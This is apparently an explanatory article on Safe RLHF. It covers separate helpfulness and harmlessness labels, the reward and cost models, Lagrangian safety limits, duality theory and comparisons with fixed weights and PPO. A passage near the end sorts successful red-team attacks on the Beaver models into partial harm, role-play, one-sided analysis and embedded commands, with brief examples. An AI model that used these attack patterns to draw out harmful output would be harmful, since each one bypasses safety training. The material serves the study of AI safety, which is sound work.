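The first example below is the serial killer request from Dai and colleagues. The other two come from a later dataset with the same kinds of labels, described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024).

| Request | Response A | Response B | More helpful | Less harmful | Safe |
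|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to become a serial killer | Declines and mentions legal risks | Complies at length | B | A | A only |
| How to steal secrets from a government database | Describes an attack in detail | Describes a similar attack more briefly | A | B | Neither |
| How to bribe an official without leaving evidence | Suggests ways to hide the payment | Warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer | B | B | B only |

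The two rankings conflict in the first two cases but agree in the bribery case, where annotators also found the lawful advice more helpful. The scheme needs safety labels as well as rankings because a ranking only records which response is less harmful, not whether either is safe. In the database case, Response B is the less harmful of the two but is still harmful.

### The reward model and the cost model

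The reward model uses the standard pipeline's loss, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) averaged over all pairs, where y_w is now the more helpful response. Annotators ignored safety when ranking helpfulness, so this model can give a high reward to a well-organised plan for a crime and would be dangerous as the only training signal.

The cost model c(x,y) learns from the harmlessness data. Let y₁ be the more harmful response in a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, and let s be +1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled harmless. The loss is

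$$L_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\big)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_1\, c(x,y_1)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_2\, c(x,y_2)\big)\big]$$

The first term of the cost model's loss is another Bradley–Terry loss, which trains the model to assign a higher cost to the more harmful of two responses. The second is a classification term, which pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it.

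Dai and colleagues show that the classification term also fits the Bradley–Terry model. Imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to zero. If y is harmful, it should count as more harmful than y₀, and the model gives that outcome a probability of

$$\sigma\big(c(x,y) - c(x,y_0)\big) = \sigma\big(c(x,y)\big)$$

If y is harmless, y₀ should count as more harmful than y, which has probability σ(0 − c(x,y)) = σ(−c(x,y)). Both cases can be written as σ(s·c(x,y)), the expression in the loss. Each safety label therefore adds a comparison between y and y₀, and nobody has to write y₀.

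These extra comparisons set the zero point of the cost scale. With rankings alone, the zero point is arbitrary and could differ between prompts, because the ranking term compares only responses to the same prompt. Safe RLHF's limit on average cost would then be meaningless, since a cost of zero might mean mild harm on one prompt and serious harm on another.

The ranking term is also useful because labels alone do not distinguish a slightly harmful response from a very harmful one. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less.

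Both models start from LLaMA-7B. In the second and third rounds of training, the researchers added 0.01 times the squared score to each model's loss, which discourages very large scores.

### A worked example

If the cost model gives the harmful reply to the serial killer request a cost of 1.2 and the refusal a cost of −0.8, the ranking term is −log σ(2.0), or 0.13. The label terms are −log σ(1.2), or 0.26, for the harmful reply and −log σ(0.8), or 0.37, for the refusal. The total is 0.76.

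The table compares this with three other cases. In the second row, both costs are 2 points higher. The last two rows concern the database request, where both responses are harmful.

| Pair | Costs of y₁ and y₂ | Ranking term | Label term for y₁ | Label term for y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful, one harmless | 1.2 and −0.8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| One harmful, one harmless | 3.2 and 1.2 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
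| Both harmful | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| Both harmful | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 1.76 |

Raising both costs leaves the ranking term at 0.13 but more than doubles the total, because the refusal now has a positive cost, which marks it as harmful. In the last row, the ranking is correct, but the less harmful response has a negative cost, which wrongly marks it as safe. The label term penalises this error, so training pushes both costs above zero.

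### Do separate labels make people agree more?

To test the benefit of separation, Dai and colleagues had the first-round responses labelled again with one overall preference. As noted earlier, crowdworkers agreed 61.65 percent of the time on this combined label, compared with 69.00 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety. Random choices between two responses would agree half the time, so the differences are larger relative to chance. Agreement was about 12 points above chance for the combined label, 19 for helpfulness and 17 for safety.

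The researchers also checked 10 percent of the crowdworkers' labels, and approved at least 90 percent of those under the separate scheme but less than 80 percent under the combined one. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers accepted a batch of separate labels only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the sample. Practice may also have affected agreement. In the BeaverTails project, crowdworkers' agreement with the researchers began at 60 to 70 percent and took two months to reach about 90.

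Separating helpfulness from harmlessness evidently does not guarantee high agreement. The full BeaverTails dataset has 361,903 comparisons for each quality, and Ji and colleagues report that crowdworkers agreed 62.39 percent of the time on helpfulness and 60.91 percent on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues found about the same rate for the combined label, but they used different responses, so the figures are not directly comparable. Crowdworkers agreed much more often, 81.68 percent of the time, on whether a response was safe.

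The later PKU-SafeRLHF dataset has both separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness and combined labels for the same responses. Ji, Hong and colleagues used it to train three versions of Alpaca, built on successive generations of LLaMA, and compared each with its starting model.

| Starting model | Helpfulness win rate, combined labels | Helpfulness win rate, separate labels | Harmlessness win rate, combined labels | Harmlessness win rate, separate labels |
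|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (LLaMA) | 81.4% | 87.3% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| Alpaca 2 (Llama 2) | 84.3% | 87.4% | 88.6% | 94.0% |
| Alpaca 3 (Llama 3) | 82.5% | 87.8% | 86.8% | 92.5% |

Separate labels did better in every comparison, though only slightly on harmlessness for the oldest model. But the researchers used Safe RLHF with the separate labels and ordinary RLHF with the combined ones, so the training method may explain part of the difference.

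### How accurate are the two models?

Dai and colleagues trained a new reward model and a new cost model in each of three rounds. For evaluation, they also trained a unified pair on a balanced sample from all three rounds. The table shows how often the models matched the annotators' judgements on test data.

| Test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, more helpful response | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
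| Cost model, more harmful response | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The cost model's ranking accuracy barely changed between rounds, but its accuracy on the safety label fell by about ten points after the first round. A likely reason is that the data became harder. From the second round on, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that exposed its weaknesses to the dataset. The responses also came from models that had been through safety training, so harmful responses were probably less obvious.

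Disagreement between annotators also limits these scores. If annotators make independent errors at the same rate, agreement of 81.68 percent implies that each is right about 90 percent of the time, so even a perfect model would match one annotator's labels only about 90 percent of the time. By that standard, 85 percent is a good result, and the first round's 95.62 percent suggests unusually clear cases or clean labels. But in training, a model with 85 percent accuracy would still put about one response in seven on the wrong side of zero.

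Some independent evidence supports using zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Ji, Hong and colleagues asked people to grade the safety of responses on a scale where 3 or lower meant unsafe, and compared the grades with a cost model's scores. A score of zero fell between grades 3 and 4, which matches the boundary on the human scale.

### Whose judgements are these?

One annotation firm supplied all 70 annotators for the Safe RLHF data. They came from a pool of about 200 candidates, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90 percent of a test. This screening makes the labels more consistent, but it also selects people who already agree with the researchers. Ji and colleagues, who selected a team of the same size in the same way, acknowledge that their annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in their data.

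In early discussions with the firm, Dai and colleagues learned that crowdworkers might struggle to understand the separate criteria. The researchers wrote two guides, one with examples of each category of harm and the other explaining how ranking for helpfulness differs from ranking for harmlessness.

The harm categories were fixed in advance, and some reflect debatable judgements. The BeaverTails guide, on which Dai and colleagues modelled theirs, classifies encouraging people to join demonstrations under violence and incitement, and treats strong opinions on political questions as unsafe. The categories also overlap, and there are few examples of child abuse or animal abuse.

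The helpfulness and harmlessness rankings can both miss factual errors. Under the BeaverTails guide, a false statement is harmful only if it concerns safety, law or morality. One of the guide's examples of a safe answer describes the events of January 6, 2021, as a presidential election in Ukraine. The guide also told annotators to ignore correctness when ranking helpfulness, so a false but relevant and persuasive answer could rank high on both.

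The data are also single-turn. When Ji and colleagues took prompts from red-teaming conversations, they kept only the opening question. The data therefore contain no conversations in which a user begins innocently and works towards a harmful request. Dai and colleagues list longer conversations as future work.

### PKU-SafeRLHF and label noise

PKU-SafeRLHF expands the scheme to 19 harm categories and adds three severity levels. Minor harm needs no outside intervention, moderate harm requires help from authorities or professionals, and severe harm affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The dataset has 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels and 166,800 preference comparisons. Language models wrote 77.6 percent of the prompts. The annotation guide now makes accuracy the first test of helpfulness, which closes part of the gap in the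 BeaverTails instructions.

Ji, Hong and colleagues found that human annotators labeled inconsistently even after extensive training, so they had GPT-4 suggest and explain labels to a team of 28 annotators. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 86.2 percent of the time, compared with 83.8 percent for the crowdworkers. GPT-4 also did the first quality check, before two rounds of human checks, so that first check was less likely to catch wrong GPT-4 suggestions that annotators had accepted.

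In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that an average of 6.16 percent of labels were wrong across 11 datasets drawn from several safety benchmarks, including BeaverTails and Safe RLHF's data. Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026), in *CourtGuard*, also report label noise in existing safety benchmarks. They ran 21 automated safety judges on 180 examples from each dataset. The best judge matched 93 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF labels but only 80 percent of the BeaverTails labels. Different definitions of harm may explain some of that gap, so the gap does not measure label errors directly.

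A larger problem arises when researchers use the harmlessness ranking without the safety labels. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o-mini check 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF before using them for DPO. It classified 82.2 percent of the preferred responses as unsafe. Only 16 percent of the pairs had a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, and the researchers discarded the rest. Most of the unsafe preferred responses need not be annotation errors, since a preferred response only has to be the safer of the two. The cost model can handle pairs in which both responses are unsafe because the safety labels train it to give both a positive cost. Ordinary DPO uses only the preference, so it trains the policy to favour one harmful response over another.

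## How does Safe RLHF enforce a safety limit during training?

Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a chosen limit. The cost model scores how harmful each response is, but the limit is needed to determine how much helpfulness the policy should give up for safety. Training adjusts the weight on cost until the policy meets the limit.

This approach comes from safe reinforcement learning, which mostly deals with robots and control systems. A robot might have to reach a goal quickly while keeping collisions rare. Such a problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more costs added and a limit on each. In Safe RLHF, the state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward and cost models score the response once it is complete.

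### From every response to the average response

Dai and colleagues start from the rule one would ideally want, in which no response may have a positive cost:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

They then replace it with a limit on the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le 0$$

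$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d$$

The new condition means that the average cost must be at most −d, so a larger d makes the limit stricter.

Safe RLHF limits the average cost of responses instead of requiring every response to be safe, because reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee the stricter rule. It learns from samples, which can estimate an average but cannot prove that no harmful response exists. The stricter rule is also impossible to satisfy exactly, because a language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. A limit on the average avoids both problems, and PPO can reduce average cost in the same way that it increases average reward. However, very safe responses can offset harmful ones in the average.

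### The multiplier as a price on harm

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises one quantity and has no place for a separate limit. The Lagrangian method, a standard technique in constrained optimisation, moves the limit into the objective by multiplying it by a new variable λ:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\pi) + \lambda\, J_C(\pi)\big]$$

This is the same problem, as we can see by fixing the policy and choosing the λ that makes the expression largest. If the policy breaks the limit, J_C is positive, and the expression grows without bound as λ increases. If the policy meets the limit, J_C is zero or negative, so the expression is largest at λ = 0, where it equals −J_R. A policy that minimises this largest value must therefore meet the limit and earn the most reward among the policies that do.

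For a given λ, training pushes the policy to maximise r − λc on average, so each unit of cost cancels λ units of reward. Suppose the policy can either comply with a harmful request, for a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, or decline it, for a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. At λ = 0, complying scores higher, with 3 against 0. At λ = 1, declining scores higher, with 0 + 4 = 4 against 3 − 2 = 1. The two score equally at λ = 0.5.

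### One training step

Safe RLHF extends the PPO loop as follows:

1. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts. Dai and colleagues sampled two per prompt.
2. The reward model and the cost model each score the finished responses.
3. The KL penalty is split in half at each token. One half comes off the reward and the other goes onto the cost:

$$\hat r_t = r_t - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad \hat c_t = c_t + \tfrac{\beta}{2}\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

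4. Two value networks, one for reward and one for cost, give each token a reward advantage and a cost advantage.
5. Each advantage gives a PPO loss. The reward loss gets a weight of 1/(1+λ) and the cost loss a weight of λ/(1+λ), with the sign of the cost loss reversed because training should lower cost:

$$L = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,L_R - \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,L_C$$

6. The policy takes a step that reduces L, and λ then rises or falls according to the recent average cost.

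The training loop needs six networks instead of standard PPO's four because it adds the cost model and a second value network. Dai and colleagues also add a loss for imitating the Alpaca demonstrations, which helps the policy retain what it learned in supervised fine-tuning.

The weights determine what happens when the two advantages conflict. Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 0.8 and a cost advantage of 0.5, so it makes the response both more helpful and more harmful than expected. Ignoring clipping, the combined advantage is (0.8 − 0.5λ)/(1+λ):

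| λ | Weight on reward | Weight on cost | Combined advantage | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | Much more probable |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | Slightly more probable |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.18 | Less probable |

Dividing by 1+λ stops the policy's steps from growing as λ rises. Without it, the cost term at λ = 9 would be nine times as large as at λ = 1, which could destabilise training. The division is common in safe reinforcement learning. For example, the PPO variant described in *The Lagrange Algorithms*, part of the documentation for the open-source library OmniSafe, uses it.

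The division also explains the split KL penalty. The two halves add up to (1+λ)β/2, and dividing by 1+λ leaves β/2, whatever the value of λ. Compared with the reward, however, the penalty does grow. Multiplying the whole objective by 1+λ gives

$$r - \lambda c - \frac{\beta(1+\lambda)}{2}\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

The KL coefficient is the usual β at λ = 1 and 2β at λ = 3, so a larger penalty on harm also means a larger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

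As written, the clipping in the published cost loss fails to limit policy changes that reduce cost. Dai and colleagues use PPO's usual clipped formula, which suits a quantity that training increases, but training reduces cost. The OmniSafe version avoids this problem by combining the reward and cost advantages before computing the PPO loss.

### How λ rises and falls

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ:

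$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C(\pi_k)$$

α is the learning rate for λ. Safe RLHF estimates J_C from a moving average of the cost model's scores, so that one unusual batch does not change λ much. Updating ln λ instead of λ keeps λ positive. The extra factor of λ_k on the right appears because the slope of λJ_C with respect to ln λ is λJ_C.

Suppose λ = 1, α = 0.04 and d = 3, so the average cost must be at most −3. Two updates might go like this:

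- **The average cost is +2.** J_C is 2 + 3 = 5, so ln λ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and λ becomes about 1.22.
- **The average cost is −5.** J_C is −5 + 3 = −2, so ln λ falls by 0.04 × 1.22 × 2, or about 0.098, to 0.102. λ becomes about 1.11.

The weight on reward falls from 0.50 to 0.45 after the first update and rises to 0.47 after the second. Negative scores mean harmless responses, but an average cost of −1 would still raise λ because it is above the limit of −3.

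The logarithm also makes λ rise slowly from low values. The more common update, described in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), adds αJ_C to λ itself and resets any negative result to zero. If λ is 0.1, α is 0.04 and J_C stays at 5, the common update takes λ past 1 in five steps. The logarithmic version needs more than 40 because each change is also multiplied by the small current value of λ. A policy that becomes harmful again after a long safe period may therefore face only a weak penalty at first.

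### What a limit of −3 means

Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds and changed several settings between them:

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost, −d | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting value of λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate for λ, α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KL coefficient, β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weight on imitation | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The limit in the first round required only that the average response sit on the border between safe and unsafe, and the starting model's responses already fell about evenly on either side. The later rounds required a clear safety margin and changed λ four times as fast for the same violation. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference, so the KL penalty restricted how far the model moved within a round but not over all three.

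The team introduced d to control how likely the policy is to produce harmful responses, but the limit is in the cost model's units and does not set a probability. A single response with a cost of −3 has a probability of σ(−3), or about 5 percent, of counting as harmful, but an average cost of −3 doesn't imply the same figure. In the earlier example, complying costs 2 and declining costs −4, so a policy that complies one time in six has an average cost of

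$$\tfrac{1}{6}\times 2 + \tfrac{5}{6}\times(-4) = -3$$

This policy meets the limit exactly, yet one response in six has a positive cost, which marks it as harmful. Averaging the logistic probabilities instead of the costs gives about a 16 percent chance of harm, three times the figure the limit seems to imply.

The same limit can also be stricter in one round than in another, because each round had a newly trained cost model. A more confident model gives scores further from zero, which makes an average of −3 easier to reach. The penalty on large scores in the second and third rounds probably made −3 a stricter limit than it would have been for the first cost model.

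*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead sets the limit relative to the starting model, requiring the trained policy to be safer than this reference model by a fixed margin. If the reference model's average cost is 1, a required improvement of 4 gives the same limit of −3. The two forms are mathematically equivalent for a given cost model, but the margin does not change if the cost model's scores are all too high or too low on some prompts, because the error affects both policies equally. Safe RLHF relies on its safety labels to prevent such errors. A margin does not need a meaningful zero, but it shows only that the final policy is safer than the reference model, not whether it is safe.

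### Why one fixed weight can give the same optimum

In theory, a constant weight can achieve the same result as a changing λ under certain conditions. There is then a single weight λ* for which maximising reward minus λ* times cost gives the same policy as the constrained problem. This result is called strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Their proof requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

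The proof relies on mixing policies. Suppose one policy has an average reward of 1 and an average cost of −4, and another has an average reward of 3 and an average cost of 0. Tossing a coin before each response to decide which policy to use gives an average reward of 2 and an average cost of −2. So if we plot the best achievable reward against the cost limit, the curve never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This means there is a straight line that touches the curve at the chosen limit and lies on or above it everywhere else. The slope of that line is λ*, the extra reward achievable per unit increase in the cost limit.

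Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply the argument to Safe RLHF's objective with a KL penalty of fixed strength β. For any fixed λ, the best policy has the same form as in the derivation of DPO, with r − λc in place of the reward:

$$\pi_\lambda = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{Z_\lambda}\; e^{(r-\lambda c)/\beta}$$

As before, Z_λ makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one.

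They also prove that the average cost of this policy never rises as λ increases. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, then λ* is zero. Otherwise, λ* is the weight at which the average cost equals the limit.

The earlier example shows how this works. Suppose the reference model complies half the time and β is 1, which is larger than in practice but keeps the numbers readable:

| λ | Value of complying, r − λc | Value of declining, r − λc | Share that comply | Average cost |
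|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 95% | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 50% | −1.00 |
| 0.77 | 1.46 | 3.08 | 17% | −3.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5% | −3.72 |

For a limit of −3, λ* is about 0.77. Ordinary RLHF with the weight fixed at 0.77 would reach the same policy, but Safe RLHF finds the weight during training, raising λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. Because the ideal end point is the same, any advantage over fixed weights in an experiment must come from a better choice of weight or from the course of training. With Safe RLHF's own KL term, the fixed-weight run would also need a KL coefficient of β(1+λ*)/2 to match exactly.

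The KL penalty matters for this equivalence because it leaves only one best policy for each λ. Without it, the policy in the example would always comply when λ is below 0.5 and always decline when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture would be equally good, so training with that weight would not favor the one that complies one time in six. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar case, in which an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible elsewhere. The duality gap is zero, but no fixed combination of rewards ensures that the agent learns to divide its time correctly.

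Even when a suitable fixed weight exists, finding it can be as hard as solving the reinforcement learning problem itself, as Paternain and colleagues note, because a weight's effect on the final policy is hard to predict. The right weight also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every reward and the KL coefficient would double λ* but leave the limit on cost unchanged. An adjustable multiplier is therefore useful when each round brings new reward and cost models, as in Safe RLHF. For a language model, one can also estimate λ* directly by applying the formula for π_λ to samples of the reference model's responses.

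### Which conditions fail in practice

The requirements that scores be bounded and that Slater's condition hold are fairly easy to meet. Slater's condition requires that some policy have an average cost below the limit, and sufficiently cautious responses should achieve this unless the limit is lower than any score the cost model gives. The larger problems come from training a finite network for a limited time.

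The duality argument treats the policy as a free choice of probabilities, but training changes a network's weights. Averaging the weights of two networks does not generally produce a mixture of their policies, so the problem loses the convexity that the proof relies on. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting duality gap is small if the network can closely imitate any policy, because the gap is at most proportional to the error of the imitation. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which uses GRPO and Lagrange multipliers to train language models to write database queries, reaches a similar conclusion. These results support the duality argument for large networks, but they do not guarantee that training will find the best policy a network can represent.

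The theory also assumes that the policy is close to the best one for the current λ before λ changes again, because otherwise the average cost doesn't reliably show which way λ should move. Safe RLHF instead alternates between updating the policy and λ, without training the policy to completion for each value of λ. Huang and colleagues argue that this can lead to poor convergence, because the cost of a partly trained policy is a misleading guide to the right λ.

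Paternain and colleagues measured the effect of such incomplete training in a small navigation experiment. An agent had to reach a goal by crossing one of two bridges, and the constraint required it to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When they computed the exact best policy for each λ, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they updated the policy only once for each change in λ, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases, so incomplete training did little harm here, but the task was far simpler than training a language model.

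Even with exact policy updates, training may not settle on the right policy. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out that the usual guarantees cover the average over all training steps, whereas developers deploy the final model. In their example with two possible responses, the policy and the multiplier kept oscillating around the solution. Each round of Safe RLHF ended after three or four passes over the prompts, and nothing in the method ensures that the multiplier λ has stopped changing by then.

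Spoor and colleagues tested how closely fixed and changing multipliers agree. They used PPO on eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten runs per setting. For the fixed multipliers, they trained policies with 25 values of λ on each task and chose the value that best matched each limit. They compared these fixed multipliers with the common update rule, which changes λ itself instead of its logarithm.

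Neither approach was consistently better. Average cost over ten runs exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 settings with the fixed weight and in 4 with the changing multiplier. The largest excess was 27 percent with the fixed weight and about 11 percent with the changing multiplier. The fixed weight also sometimes kept cost further below the limit than necessary. On a task that required moving in a circle, with a cost limit of 25, its average cost was 4.75, compared with 19.94 for the changing multiplier, yet it earned a slightly higher return (45.16 against 41.80).

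These robots were trained without a reference model or KL penalty, so the figures may not carry over to language models. They suggest that adjusting λ helps a policy end up near its limit, even if it does not improve the theoretical optimum. Results varied widely between runs, and a method that met the limit on average could still produce policies that exceeded it. Spoor and colleagues therefore ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

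## How large are Safe RLHF's gains, and what causes them?

Three rounds of Safe RLHF cut Alpaca-7B's share of harmful responses from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent, and human judges found the final model much more helpful. The cause is less clear, because Safe RLHF changes the labels, scoring models, training objective and data all at once. Xu and colleagues later used ordinary PPO with a single preference label and reached a higher safety rate than a released Beaver model, which was trained with Safe RLHF.

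### From Alpaca to Beaver

Dai and colleagues named the models from the three rounds Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. Each round used new responses, labels and scoring models, and the second and third rounds added prompts from red-teaming.

Safe RLHF started from Alpaca-7B partly because the model gave both harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt. Progress is easy to see in such a model, but it also has more room for improvement than one that has already had safety training.

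The test set combined new prompts for each of the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets that were not in the training data, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Judges compared the models' responses in pairs, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and the researchers converted the win rates into Elo scores. The table shows Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B and the win rate that each lead implies.

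| Quality | Elo lead, human judges | Implied win rate | Elo lead, GPT-4 | Implied win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 363.86 | 89% | 244.91 | 80% |
| Harmlessness | 237.98 | 80% | 268.31 | 82% |

Human evaluators and GPT-4 agree that helpfulness and harmlessness both improved a lot, but GPT-4's judgments of the two overlap. Its instructions for judging harmlessness told it to favour responses that follow the user's instructions and, among safe responses, those that add helpful information. The project's own crowdworkers supplied the safety labels, so the 2.45 percent figure measures how well Beaver-v3 learned the project's standard of harm, which an outside judge might not share.

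As measured by the researchers' scoring models, the first two rounds of Safe RLHF mainly lowered cost, while the third raised reward and kept most responses harmless. An adjustable weight on cost should produce this pattern.

### Do separate labels explain the gains?

Dai and colleagues also trained a policy with ordinary PPO, using the single overall preferences they had collected for the first-round responses. In GPT-4 evaluations against Alpaca-7B, this policy was notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

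This fits the idea that a single label hides how annotators weigh safety, and the crowdworkers did agree less often on the overall preference. However, the single-label run also lacked safety labels, a cost model and a limit on cost, and any of these differences could have caused the gap. A cleaner test would keep the separate judgements, combine them into one label by a fixed rule, and train on that label. Xu and colleagues did roughly this, and their policy was very safe.

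### Does the cost model need both kinds of data?

Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier. One plausible reason is that, without rankings, the policy gets little credit for making severely harmful responses only mildly harmful.

The classifier may also have changed the meaning of the limit. If it scored safe responses at −8 and harmful ones at 4, a policy that was harmful two-thirds of the time would have an average cost of zero and meet the first round's limit. Dai and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted the limit to the classifier's scale, so the poor result could come from a looser constraint as well as from missing information.

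Safe RLHF did not train a cost model on rankings alone. The paper argues that without the safety labels, there would be no basis for adjusting the multiplier, and the method would reduce to fixed weighting.

### Does the moving multiplier beat a fixed weight?

The most direct test of the Lagrange multiplier compared Safe RLHF with policies trained on r − νc with a constant weight ν. Dai and colleagues set ν to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and GPT-4 again compared each policy with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights each improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

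In theory, some fixed weight should have the same optimum as Safe RLHF, so this result needs another explanation. The right weight may have been between the values tested. In the earlier example with two possible responses and a cost limit of −3, the ideal weight was 0.77. The nearest weights in this experiment are 0.5 and 1. A weight of 0.5 would give an average cost of −1.00, which breaks the limit, while a weight of 1 would give −3.72, which meets the limit but cuts the average reward from 0.50 to 0.14.

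The size of the updates may also differ. Safe RLHF divides its combined loss by 1 + λ, but the fixed-weighting formula does not. Unless the code rescales the loss, a weight of 100 makes the cost term far outweigh both the KL penalty and the imitation loss. The policies with the highest weights could then do badly because they drift too far from the starting model, not just because they overemphasize safety.

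Dai and colleagues also report no repeated runs. In robot experiments by Spoor and colleagues, results varied widely between runs, and neither adjusting the weight during training nor keeping it fixed was consistently better. The experiment by Dai and colleagues supports the claim that adjusting the weight found a better balance than any of the seven fixed weights they tried, but it is weak evidence that a well-chosen fixed weight would do worse.

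### What did the new data and red-teaming add?

By the second round, the model already handled most of the original safety prompts, so the researchers looked for new ones that it did not. They sorted their successful attacks into four types:

- **Partial harm.** Asked about the ideal murder weapon, Beaver-v1 declined to answer but suggested a small concealed knife or a semiautomatic gun in the same response.
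- **Role-play.** The prompt asks the model to speak as someone with hateful views.
- **One-sided analysis.** Beaver-v2 listed the advantages of restricting access to education when a prompt asked for them, although a direct question about whether such restrictions are beneficial drew a negative answer.
- **Embedded commands.** Beaver-v1 wrote a Python program that judged government officials by race, although it did not produce harmful output when asked for such a judgement directly.

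Beaver-v3 refused the paper's examples of all four types. This suggests that the new prompts were useful, but the experiment does not measure how much they contributed. The researchers did not run three rounds of ordinary RLHF or fixed weighting with the same red-teaming data. They also changed the cost limit and other training settings between rounds, so even the differences between Beaver versions have several possible causes.

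The test set also complicates comparisons between rounds. Its red-teaming prompts had succeeded against Beaver-v1 or Beaver-v2, so they make those versions look worse. Beaver-v3 had also trained on prompts from the same attacks. The choice of prompts distorts the total improvement over Alpaca-7B less, because they were not selected for succeeding against Alpaca.

### Ordinary PPO with a safety-first label

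Xu and colleagues merged Safe RLHF's labels into a single preference. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the less harmful one otherwise. This rule selects the refusal for the serial killer request. Both responses to the request to steal secrets from a government database are harmful, so the rule selects the less harmful attack.

They then trained an ordinary reward model on the merged preferences and optimised against it with PPO, without a cost model or a multiplier. They scored the results with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues released. In the table, helpfulness is the difference in average reward from the released Beaver model, and a lower cost means less harm.

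| Starting model | Method | Helpfulness against Beaver | Average cost | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | Released Beaver | 0 | −6.59 | 89.6% |
| Llama 1 7B | SFT | −2.26 | 0.78 | 46.5% |
| Llama 1 7B | DPO | −2.70 | −6.38 | 93.1% |
| Llama 1 7B | Iterative DPO | −2.79 | −11.86 | 100.0% |
| Llama 1 7B | PPO | +0.66 | −10.22 | 98.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
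| Llama 2 7B | Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
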